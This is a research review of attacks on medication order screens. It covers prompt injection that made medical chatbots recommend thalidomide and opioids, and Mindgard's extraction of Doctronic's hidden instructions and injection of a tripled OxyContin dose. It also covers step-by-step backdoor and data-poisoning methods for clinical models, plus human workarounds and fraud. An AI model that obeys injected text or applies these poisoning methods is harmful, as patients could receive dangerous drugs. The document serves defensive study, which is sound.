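*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes prompt injection as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data. The confusion is possible because of how a language model receives its input. The application joins the designer's instructions, the order, the patient's notes and any retrieved guidelines into one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token, given everything before it:

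p(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The model adds a token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers usually mark where each part of the input begins, and they train models to give the designer's instructions priority. But the marks are also part of the sequence, and any token can influence the answer. The priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation guarantees it.

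A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness. If someone types a sentence into the creatinine field, the software may reject it or fail to read it as a number, but the sentence can't change the rule.

Clinical notes make the problem harder because they are full of legitimate instructions to other clinicians, such as "Stop the heparin tonight" and "do not give penicillin." An order screen should use these sentences as information about the patient's care, but ignore any sentence that tells the screen what to report. Deleting every command from the notes would remove both the injected sentence and the penicillin warning.

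In a direct injection, the attacker types misleading text into the model's conversation. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material that the application later passes to the model, such as a referral letter or a guideline. Jailbreaking is a related technique in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards, for example through role-play. An order screen that runs automatically may have no conversation, so indirect injection is usually the more relevant threat.

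### Injected text in conversations with patients

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested prompt injection in simulated conversations between patients and language models, using 12 scenarios. The unsafe recommendations included red ginseng for patients with a chronic disease, the opioid oxycodone for a cough or a headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

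Each conversation had six turns. At the third, software added hidden text to the patient's message. For some scenarios, this text was adapted to the patient's situation. For most of the highest-risk ones, it contained invented research findings or guideline excerpts. The team checked whether the model gave the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn and whether the recommendation persisted at the sixth. They ran every scenario three times on each of three inexpensive models, with and without the hidden text, for 216 conversations in total.

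| Model | Unsafe at the fourth turn | Still unsafe at the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without the injection, the models gave the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn in only four of 108 conversations, so the added text clearly caused the failures. The exception was opioids at the sixth turn, where a mildly inappropriate recommendation appeared in ten of 36 conversations without an injection and 18 of 36 with one.

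Claude-3-haiku never recommended thalidomide, but the other two models did so in all six attempts. (The paper gives a success rate of 91.7% for the most harmful scenarios and 93.3% for the next level down. These labels appear to be swapped, since the five most harmful scenarios account for 45 trials, and 42 of 45 is 93.3%.)

In October 2025, the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, using a refined attack in which malicious code in the patient's browser altered the first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without the attack, none of the models recommended thalidomide. The results show that more capable models were still vulnerable, but five runs per model are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate of about 48%,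 and the test covered only one scenario. The companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

The browser attack is also an odd way to test a model, because code that can rewrite a patient's message before it leaves the browser can probably rewrite the answer when it comes back. In that case, even a perfectly robust model would not protect the patient. The result is more useful as evidence of how the models respond to adversarial text, however it reaches them.

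The experiment can't separate the effect of injected instructions from the effect of false content, because many of the injections contained both. The distinction matters for defenses, since a model that ignored every hidden command could still recommend the wrong drug if it relied on a fabricated guideline.

### Direct and indirect injection compared

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi), released in February 2026, is a benchmark built to compare the two routes. Only 1,226 of its 9,697 items are attacks, and the rest are harmless or borderline questions. The hostile text is in the user's question in the 644 direct attacks, and in a document that the application has retrieved, such as a false guideline update, in the 582 indirect ones.

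Another language model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The benchmark's main measure, the Clinical Harm Event Rate, is the share of attacks that lead to an answer rated 3 or 4. The table shows results for six of the 13 models, tested without defences. All 13 are older models that anyone can download, and the last three in the table have extra medical training.

| Model | Direct: severe harm | Indirect: severe harm | Indirect: moderate or severe harm |
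|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.7% | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 94.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

Across all 13 models, direct attacks caused severe harm in 64% to 99% of cases and indirect attacks in 2% to 64%. Medical training did not make models safer, and several medical models were among the worst. Four simple defences, used separately or together, never brought the rate of severe harm from direct attacks below 50.7%.

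Indirect injection may be more dangerous than these figures suggest. The direct attacks started from medical examination questions and the indirect ones from questions about research papers, so they differed in subject as well as in where the hostile text appeared. An examination question about treatment gives a model more opportunity to recommend something dangerous than a question about a paper does. Indirect attacks also caused at least moderate harm in more than half of cases for every model.

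The absolute rates are uncertain too. The model that rated the answers, Qwen-2.5-72B, gave a usable rating only 72.8% of the time, and *MPIB* counts every unusable rating as unsafe, which probably inflates the rates. Qwen-2.5-72B also helped build the benchmark and was one of the 13 models tested. When a different model rated the answers, the ranking for indirect attacks sometimes changed considerably. The test set contains 131 attacks, so one answer moves a model's rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

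The indirect test also assumes that the application has already retrieved the altered document. The risk in a hospital would depend on how often that happens and how the model responds.

### The Doctronic test

The best-documented test of a medical product on the market involves Doctronic, a New York company that runs an online clinic and makes a medical chatbot. Utah waived some rules so that Doctronic's software could renew certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor's direct approval. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* says this pilot began in December 2025, while MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* says January 2026.

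On 9 January 2026, Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI systems, began testing Doctronic's public chatbot. It published its results on 3 March in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. The testers persuaded the chatbot to reveal its roughly 60 pages of hidden instructions. They then gave it invented announcements from official-sounding bodies. The chatbot repeated false claims about vaccines, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and gave instructions for making it.

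In the test most relevant to prescribing, one of the invented announcements raised the standard starting dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, to 30 mg every 12 hours, about three times the usual amount. A tester then posed as a patient with chronic back pain, asked only for the standard dose and requested a consultation with a doctor.

Before such a consultation, Doctronic's software writes a visit note summarising the case for the doctor. The note recommended the tripled dose without showing that the figure came from the patient, so it looked like the software's own clinical advice. Mindgard also reports that the software stored the note and added it to the patient's later conversations, where the false dose reappeared without a new attack.

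The test shows that a patient could put a false dose into a document meant for a doctor. Because Mindgard did not request any prescriptions or interfere with real consultations, the test doesn't show whether a doctor would have approved the dose. Mindgard notes that US doctors cannot prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person, but argues that the same method would work for other drugs.

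Before publishing, Mindgard opened a support ticket with the other company on 23 January. An employee replied the same day and passed the findings to colleagues. An automated message closed the ticket two days later. Mindgard wrote on 27 January that the problem remained and that it intended to publish, and another automated message closed the ticket on 29 January.

Doctronic did not deny that the chatbot had produced the text. Its co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News that such text "doesn't authorize a prescription" and that the Utah system was structurally different from the one Mindgard had tested. By his account, the Utah system takes medications from the patient's records and checks doses against outside databases. It can only renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a list of 190, and it can't change doses. Cases with unusual behaviour go to a doctor. He told Axios that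 all the company's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, and that outside Utah a licensed physician reviews every prescription.

Utah's Office of AI Policy agreed that the test did not reflect the system in the pilot. It said it already knew about this type of risk and had built in several safeguards, including review by physicians, who are Doctronic's employees.

It is unclear whether the Utah system shares any of the public chatbot's weaknesses. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The companies also differ on how long the effect lasted. Pavelle said that the unsafe text appeared in a single session and changed nothing for other users, whereas Mindgard reported that the visit note carried the false dose into the same user's later sessions. These statements could both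 be true, since Mindgard's concerns the same user rather than other users.

Doctronic's reply is convincing on the OxyContin example in Utah, if the pilot's limits work as described. It is weaker on the visit note. The company says a physician reviews prescriptions elsewhere in the country, but Mindgard's concern was that the note might mislead that physician. Neither side presented evidence on how often doctors accept a wrong dose from such a note.

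### From unsafe text to an unsafe action

In most of these experiments, the model's failure was to write unsafe text. A chatbot's recommendation can harm someone only if a patient follows it, a doctor adopts it or other software carries it out. Doctronic's defence depends on this separation between text and action. If ordinary software holds the list of permitted drugs and copies the dose from the existing prescription, a chatbot can write "triple the dose" without affecting the renewal. Limiting a model's permissions can therefore prevent an action even when the model's text is unsafe.

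The gap is smaller for an order screen, such as the dose check that Doctronic relies on. If a hospital uses a language model as the screen, an answer of "no problem found" may be enough for the order to proceed, because the screen is the safeguard that would have stopped it.

The failure would also be harder to notice. A pregnant patient who reads a recommendation for thalidomide can at least question it. When an order screen misses a dangerous dose, the pharmacist sees no alert, just as with a safe order. In a hospital where pharmacists skip the orders that the model passes, the drug may reach the patient without anyone checking the order again.

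## Can an order screen be corrupted through its training data?

Anyone who controls part of an order screen's training data can corrupt the screen, sometimes with very few records. The screen can then give the wrong answer even when the order under review and the patient's record are both correct. The experiments so far have attacked other clinical models. But some order screens treat whatever prescribers order often as normal, and simple arithmetic can show that this is a weakness. A screen made only of fixed rules has no training data, so an attacker would have to edit the rules.

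### How poisoned data changes a model

Training fits a model to its examples, including any false ones. The published case closest to a medication order involves warfarin, an anticoagulant with a narrow range between too low a dose and too high a dose. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) describes attacks on regression models, which predict a number, in this case the dose a patient needs. The strongest attack changed the predicted dose for half of the patients by an average of 139%, and for a tenth of those patients by 359%. A screen that compared orders with these predictions could flag correct doses and pass dangerous ones.

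*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) again studied warfarin dosing, using an attack that added only 2% poisoned samples to the training data. Trimming the training data as a defence significantly reduced the number of patients with an unacceptable predicted dose.

A hospital might notice the warfarin attacks by comparing predictions with doses known to be right. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still responds normally to ordinary inputs. To create one, the attacker adds a chosen pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples and changes their recorded answers. When someone later adds the trigger to one of those ordinary inputs, the trained model gives the answer the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't need to search the trained model for weaknesses, as in an evasion attack, but has to alter both the training data and the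 patient's record.

### Backdoors in health-record models

In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) put a backdoor into models that predict deaths in intensive care. They used data from 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III, each with 17 variables measured over 48 hours.

Random noise would make a poor trigger, because a patient's height doesn't change from hour to hour. The team therefore calculated, for each measurement, a covariance matrix C, which describes how its values at different hours vary together. They drew a random pattern t that followed C and measured its size by the Mahalanobis distance:

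d = √(tᵀ C⁻¹ t)

This distance is large when a change is unusual for that measurement. The team scaled their strongest triggers to a distance of 2, whereas random noise would average 6.89. They also did not fill in missing values, which made up about 57% of the data.

1. Add the trigger to a random selection of training records from patients who survived.
2. Change the recorded outcome of those patients to death.
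3. Train the model on the altered data.
4. Add the same trigger to the records of other survivors, and count how many the model predicts will die.

With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 97% of cases on average, across logistic regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM. The models performed about as well as before on unaltered records. The reverse attack, which hid deaths, worked about as well, although Sun and colleagues found this direction harder in their evasion attack.

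A trigger can also consist of gaps in the record. Many models receive a table, called a mask, that marks which values someone measured and which the software filled in. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, trained a network on real masks to generate a plausible one for use as the trigger. Their attack succeeded 98.5% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. Against the simplest model, poisoning 0.4% of the data was enough for a 98% success rate, while the 2021 method needed 3%.

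The poisoned models' AUPR on ordinary records fell by only 0.01 on average, so a routine evaluation would probably miss the backdoor. The attack that hid deaths, however, noticeably reduced performance on ordinary records when the team poisoned 5% of the data. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so relabelling that many deaths left the model with too few to learn from. Problem orders are usually rarer than deaths in intensive care, so an attacker who relabelled many of them might lower the screen's recall on ordinary orders enough for someone to notice.

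The missing-value attack works only if the model receives a mask and the attacker reproduces a pattern across 816 cells of the patient's record. Malicious software could reproduce that pattern, but a person entering orders by hand could not. A trigger for an order screen would probably have to be simpler, such as an unusual combination of order fields.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of security in healthcare AI, conjectures that backdoors may be harder to put into disease-risk models because their inputs are varied. The two mortality experiments suggest that attackers can overcome this obstacle.

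Clinical text can carry a trigger too. In *BadCLM* (2024), the trigger was a short string of letters inserted into the patient's notes, and the attacker trained parts of the model's attention mechanism to respond to it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a 90% success rate for this attack on predictions of death in hospital. But the attacker has to control the training process as well as the data, so the experiment is a better guide to the risk from a dishonest supplier than from someone who edits hospital records.

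Defences against poisoned text help but leave a considerable risk. *SCOUT* (2025) tested one on three small language models trained for a medical diagnosis task. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 95–100% to 25–44%.

### False medical facts in a language model's training text

A hospital that screens orders with a general language model also depends on the model's training text, much of which comes from the web. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models.

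According to the technology site TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mentioned at least one of them. The team used GPT-3.5 to write false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field with them. Models trained on the altered text made more false statements about the targeted topics and more harmful statements about other medical subjects.

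The team then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of all training tokens, but the models were still more likely to spread medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8% but does not specify whether this means percentage points. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information. The increase is more informative because models trained on clean text also make mistakes.

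The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical language models. A hospital therefore can't treat a supplier's good benchmark scores as evidence that nobody has poisoned the model.

An attacker would not need access to the developer's computers. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's senior researcher works, describes how someone could hide a false article in the code of a web page, where visitors would not see it but software collecting training text might. The team estimated that poisoning 0.001% of the two trillion tokens used to train one version of LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

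That estimate assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Fine-tuning experiments gave similar results, although further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors.

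The main experiment doesn't show that 250 false articles would change a model's advice about a drug. In that experiment, a trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish, and nothing in the clean data contradicted the false examples because ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase. But thousands of correct articles would contradict a false claim about a common drug. The attack may be easier for an obscure drug with few articles, but neither study settles this.

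Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. Their method finds the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the graph supports the stated relationship between them. It caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five would be a false alarm.

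This method could catch an order screen that recommends the wrong drug, but it may not help when the screen misses a problem. The answer "no problem found" names no drug or disease, so the software has no relationship to look up.

### Fine-tuning on harmful prescriptions

Hospitals and suppliers often fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of medical examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when those examples are harmful. The models recommended drugs, vaccines or diagnostic tests for patients described in MIMIC-III discharge notes. The team used 1,000 notes for training and 200 for testing.

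For the drug task, the harmful answers recommended both ibuprofen and warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. The team also tried a prompt attack, in which someone adds a malicious instruction to the application's own instructions, which users can't see. The table shows how often each model recommended a dangerous combination.

| Model | Normal | Malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
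|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.5% | 82.6% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 2.5% | 11.4% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

PMC-Llama, a medical model, resisted the malicious prompt mainly because it was poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning overcame that obstacle.

The harmful training barely affected GPT-4o's scores on two of three medical benchmarks. On the third, PubMedQA, the model trained on harmful drug answers scored 61.2%, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart. But a model trained on clean answers about diagnostic tests scored only 61.6%, so 61.2% would not have looked suspicious.

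These models needed no secret trigger and recommended the dangerous combination for most ordinary patients. A hospital that tested one on the actual task, using a few dozen past cases, would probably see the problem at once. A model that recommended the combination only when a rare phrase appeared in the notes would be much harder to detect.

The attacks also needed a lot of poisoned data. Success rose with the share of harmful examples, and for some tasks it kept rising until all the examples were harmful. This seems to conflict with the finding of Souly and colleagues that a small, fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. The difference may again be due to the trigger, because without one, the clean examples teach the model the opposite answer for the same kind of patient.

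Yang and colleagues suggest looking for poisoning in the model's weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B using low-rank adapters, small matrices that store the changes made during training. The largest absolute value in each matrix tended to be higher in models trained on 50% or 100% harmful answers than in one trained only on clean answers. Shrinking the weights reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 72%, but did less against others.

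Large weights are only a weak sign of corrupted training data. A hospital would need a clean version of the model for comparison, and it usually can't inspect the weights of a commercial model. The published comparison also used very high shares of harmful data, so it doesn't show whether 1% harmful data would noticeably change the weights.

### How repeated orders can silence an alert

A screen that learns from past orders needs no false articles or hidden triggers. Suppose it flags any dose that makes up less than 1% of a drug's past orders, and the hospital regularly retrains it on new orders, as Hogue and colleagues did monthly with their profile model. If the drug has N past orders, h of them at the high dose, then k more orders at that dose silence the alert when

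(h + k) / (N + k) ≥ 0.01, or k ≥ (0.01N − h) / 0.99.

| Past orders | At the high dose | Further orders needed | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 (0.2%) | 41 | 51 of 5,041 (1.01%) |
| 1,000 | 2 (0.2%) | 9 | 11 of 1,009 (1.09%) |
| 200 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 203 (1.48%) |

Rarely used drugs are the easiest to affect because they have few past orders to outweigh new ones. Retraining only on recent orders keeps the screen up to date with current practice, but it also leaves fewer past orders. If the 5,000 orders cover five years and the hospital keeps only the last year, the number of further orders needed falls from 41 to about nine.

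The screen would still flag each of these orders until the next retraining, so a pharmacist would have a chance to stop them. But rejecting them may not protect the screen, because if the training data include every submitted order, a rejected order still counts as evidence that the dose is normal.

Habit can have the same effect without an attacker. A template with the wrong default dose could produce 41 orders in a few days. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals and its application* describes an alert about the amount of liquid used to dissolve injectable esomeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. Physicians overrode it 1,239 of the 1,261 times it appeared, but overrode only 15% of all alerts. That system used fixed rules, so the alert kept appearing. A statistical screen trained on the same orders would probably have learned to accept the physicians' usual practice.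 That would be an improvement if the rule was too strict, but it would hide a real error if the physicians were wrong.

Supervised screens can learn errors from their labels. If a hospital let pharmacists skip low-risk batches, as Balestra and colleagues suggested, and then retrained the model on pharmacists' interventions, every skipped batch would count as safe because nobody had checked it. Any problem the model had missed in those batches would therefore be mislabeled in its next training set.

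### What a review of the retraining data would catch

The most useful check is to compare the screen before and after retraining. Software can list every dose that the old version flagged and the new one accepts, and a pharmacist can decide whether to keep each alert. In the example, the high dose would appear on that list whether the 41 orders came in one week or over two years. A check for sudden increases would catch the orders if they came in one week but might miss them if they were spread over two years.

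The list can't reveal a bad dosing habit that was already common when the hospital first trained the screen, because the screen never flagged the dose. To find such habits, the hospital has to compare its common doses with an outside source, such as the official drug labelling.

Reviewers should count patients and prescribers as well as orders. The three orders that silence an alert for a rare drug could all belong to one patient whose prescription a doctor renewed twice. Forty-one orders from one account would also be worth checking. Leaving cancelled and corrected orders out of the training data would keep the screen from learning mistakes that pharmacists had already caught.

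A backdoor is harder to find this way because the attacker can make the altered records look normal. But both mortality attacks changed the patients' recorded outcomes, which a reviewer could compare with the original charts. If 1% of the records are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.4% are poisoned, the same chance requires a sample of about 750. The check works only if the attacker has not changed the charts as well.

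A hospital can review its own orders in this way, but it usually has no access to the text used to train a commercial language model. It can test the finished model on its own cases, but the test would miss a backdoor unless one of the cases happened to contain the trigger.

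## Who or what would alter an order screen's inputs in practice?

Most altered inputs probably come from ordinary mistakes, and from clinicians who enter something untrue to get on with their work. Prescription fraud is also common, but the people who commit it usually find it easier to avoid a check than to fool the model behind it. There seems to be no public record of anyone manipulating a deployed order screen's model to get a real order past it.

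### Motives in billing and approval

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, makes the best-known argument that people will attack clinical models. It starts with US insurers, which use software to check billions of claims a year. Providers want the highest payment and insurers want to pay the least, which gives providers a reason to upcode. The article also describes a subtler response. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably reject that combination, and to bill instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, and the doctor has only left out the one likely to cause a refusal.

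The article then turns to prescribing, where insurers had begun to refuse opioid prescriptions on the basis of risk scores. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that her patient needs OxyContin and types particular codes or phrases into the record to guarantee approval. In their example, she changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", and the patient's risk falls from high to low. The model is hypothetical, so the example illustrates an attack but is not evidence that one would work. Lumbago is just another word for back pain, but dependence is usually a more serious diagnosis than abuse, so a lower score would be wrong even if the model were right to react to the new word.

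This argument applies most directly to insurers' software, which determines who gets paid. The motives for misleading a hospital's order screen are different because the screen usually doesn't determine payment.

### Who could do it, and what they would gain

| Who | What they can change | What they gain | An easier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | The order, diagnoses, reasons for treatment and notes | Time, or a drug they think the patient needs | Override the alert |
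| Staff member diverting drugs | Orders and parts of the chart | Drugs to use or sell | Bypass the pharmacist's check |
| Patient | Reported symptoms, history and weight; photographs; messages to a chatbot | A drug that a clinician would refuse | Try a less careful supplier |
| Outsider with stolen access | Anything the stolen account can edit | Drugs to sell | Send prescriptions from a false account |
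| Vendor or payer | Rules, thresholds, training data and guideline text | Sales, rebates or lower costs | Change or remove the check |

Prescribers have the most access to an order screen's inputs, but they often have the least need to falsify them. A doctor who can dismiss a warning with a click has no reason to change the patient's recorded creatinine. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals and found that clinicians accepted only 40% of them.

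Clinicians sometimes enter false data when the software requires an answer before they can continue. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, interviewed 17 staff members at a Dutch hospital and identified 11 lasting workarounds. One physician described making up data to get past a repeated medication pop-up that blocked prescribing until someone entered new data.

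At Oxford University Hospitals, the software requires a reason for every antimicrobial prescription. In *Driving behaviour change in antimicrobial prescription indication documentation through personalized feedback*, Jones, Ng and colleagues (2025) found 1,087 inappropriate entries, including full stops and dashes, among 336,377 prescriptions (0.32%). The rate is low, but an auditor can spot a full stop much more easily than a believable false reason.

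False but believable reasons for prescribing may be more common. The review *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* describes a 2018 study by Timmons and colleagues in which prescribers either picked a reason from a list or typed their own. The drug suited the stated reason in 94.5% of orders with a listed reason and 74.6% of orders with a typed reason, but the listed reasons were less likely to be accurate (odds ratio 0.25). A screen that relied on this field would therefore have overestimated the safety of orders with listed reasons.

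Staff who divert drugs need their orders to look normal. NADDI, an association concerned with drug diversion, carries a Justice Department announcement about a former nurse and clinic director in Tennessee. Prosecutors accused the nurse of filling fraudulent opioid prescriptions in the names of current and former hospice patients. Opioids are common in hospice care, so a screen that looks for unusual drugs would be unlikely to flag such orders. Hospital staff may also be able to avoid the screen. According to the review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, the override function on automated dispensing cabinets lets nurses take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order.

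Patients can change only the information they supply, but some prescribers rely almost entirely on that information. In STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs* (January 2026), a reporter edited photographs of herself to look heavier, and three online companies sent her prescription weight-loss drugs. Three other women told her they had done the same. In *Ensuring patient safety*, a letter in The Pharmaceutical Journal (April 2026), a pharmacist at an online pharmacy reports a significant rise over the previous six months in photographs altered with AI.

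Outsiders with stolen identities have operated on a much larger scale. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison* (January 2026) describes a group that stole the details of dozens of doctors, opened electronic prescribing accounts in their names and sent at least 5,600 fraudulent prescriptions for controlled drugs. At least one member asked a pharmacy technician how doctors normally prescribe, to help the group avoid detection. This resembles a black-box attack because the group learned what the checkers considered normal and imitated it, though the checkers may all have been people. Separately, the Department of Justice accused a Florida man of using automated programs to send thousands of prescriptions within hours under invented patient names.

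Vendors and payers control the order screen itself, so they do not need to alter its inputs. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes how Practice Fusion, which made EHR software, admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid company to influence prescribing. Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the opioid company's marketing department helped design it. The settlement also covered 13 similar arrangements, which remain allegations.

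Payers can also accept money to leave out a check. Healthcare Brew's *PBMs had hidden role in opioid crisis, NYT investigation finds* (2024) summarises evidence that pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for US insurers, withheld safeguards such as strict quantity limits on opioids in return for larger rebates. Fierce Healthcare's *Purdue Pharma’s quest to stop OxyContin preauthorizations* describes court records of a similar arrangement in West Virginia, where officials wanted doctors to seek approval before prescribing OxyContin.

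### Has anyone manipulated a deployed clinical model?

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. This still appears to be largely true in 2026. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) analysed 1,214 records of techniques used against health care from 2017 to 2024 and describes existing threat models for clinical AI as based mainly on laboratory demonstrations. It argues that the same intruders could reach AI systems with the techniques they already use. It bases this on matching a catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks to a catalogue of attacks on AI, which shows that such attacks are possible but not that they have happened.

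Several documented cases come close to altering an order screen's inputs in practice. Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot in a security test, but the test involved no real prescriptions. The edited photographs were used to obtain real drugs, but STV News does not say whether software or a person approved them. Practice Fusion's alert affected real prescribing, but the company changed the rules rather than the data they used.

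The lack of known attacks on order screens is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because a successful attack leaves no alert for staff to investigate.

### When a false entry corrects the system

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to treating doctors as attackers. An adversarial example makes a correct decision wrong, whereas a workaround corrects a wrong one. Researchers can tell them apart in a laboratory, where they know the right answer. In a clinic, the right answer for a patient is often uncertain, and then both are just changes someone made to get the result they wanted.

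The imagined doctor with the OxyContin patient has corrected the insurer's mistake if the patient needs the drug, but has defeated a safeguard if the patient doesn't. Slee argues that calling her an attacker adopts the insurer's point of view, even though insurers manipulate the system too, for example by routinely refusing claims that they later approve on appeal.

He also criticises a safeguard proposed by Finlayson and colleagues, in which the hospital stores a digital fingerprint of the data when it is captured so that investigators can detect later changes. Slee fears that this would block workarounds as well as attacks and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry staff. His worry is reasonable for images and billing records, but it applies less to the false entries in the Dutch and Oxford studies. Those entries were already false when someone typed them, so the fingerprint would match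 and the workaround would still succeed.

Evidence on overrides partly supports Slee. In the Harvard study, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. But the other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks including sharp falls in blood pressure and harm to the heart, so a doctor's confidence isn't enough to show that a warning was wrong.

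A false entry can do more lasting harm than an override, which leaves the patient's data unchanged. One physician told Boonstra and colleagues that some departments order antibiotics without an end date, so the system still lists the drugs after the patient has probably stopped taking them, and this affects the physician's own prescriptions for those patients. A workaround that helps one doctor can thus mislead the next doctor and any screen that checks the next order.

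Correcting false entries does not have to restrict doctors' choice of treatment. The Oxford team e-mailed each prescriber who had entered a meaningless reason, and the share of such entries fell from 0.40% in the first year to 0.26% in the third. The team had no comparison group, so the e-mails may not explain the whole decline. Slee's objection is strongest where a hospital tries to stop workarounds without fixing the alerts that cause them.

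### Are there simpler ways to cause harm?

Someone who can edit a patient's record can usually do harm without fooling a model. A malicious clinician could withhold a drug or give the wrong one, and a thief could use a dispensing cabinet's override. The fraud cases support this point, since the offenders used false accounts, other people's names or direct payments.

The objection doesn't apply to people who can change an input but cannot place an order. A patient can lie about their weight, and someone writing a referral letter can add text that a language model will later process. Misleading the software may be their only way to influence the order.

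It also assumes that someone else will check the order. Balestra and colleagues suggested letting pharmacists skip orders that a model rates as low-risk. If a hospital did this, a person who wants to avoid a pharmacist's review would have a new reason to fool the model. The absence of attacks on today's screens is a poor guide to what would happen if hospitals gave screens more authority.

### Changes nobody intends

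A single accidental error can affect both an order and the screen that checks it. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg (44 lb) and should get 15 mg/kg of a hypothetical drug, or 300 mg. A nurse enters the weight as 44 kg. The ordering software then suggests 660 mg, and the screen passes the order because it calculates its limit, also 660 mg, from the same wrong weight.

Similar drug names cause a different problem. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. If a doctor orders one instead of the other, the screen may catch the mistake. But if the wrong name is in the patient's medication history, the screen will compare every new order with a drug the patient doesn't take.

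Missing data can make an order look safe. A rule that searches an empty allergy field finds no allergy, just as it would for a patient who has none. Physicians sometimes leave fields empty on purpose. Boonstra and colleagues observed one doing so, and five others mentioned the practice in interviews.

Software can also use the wrong field. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that relied on diagnoses from the patient's long-term problem list when it should have used the reason for admission. A new formulary, the list of drugs a hospital stocks, can also cause errors. The model at CHU Sainte-Justine has a fixed position for each product, so a newly stocked product would have no position until the hospital updated the model.

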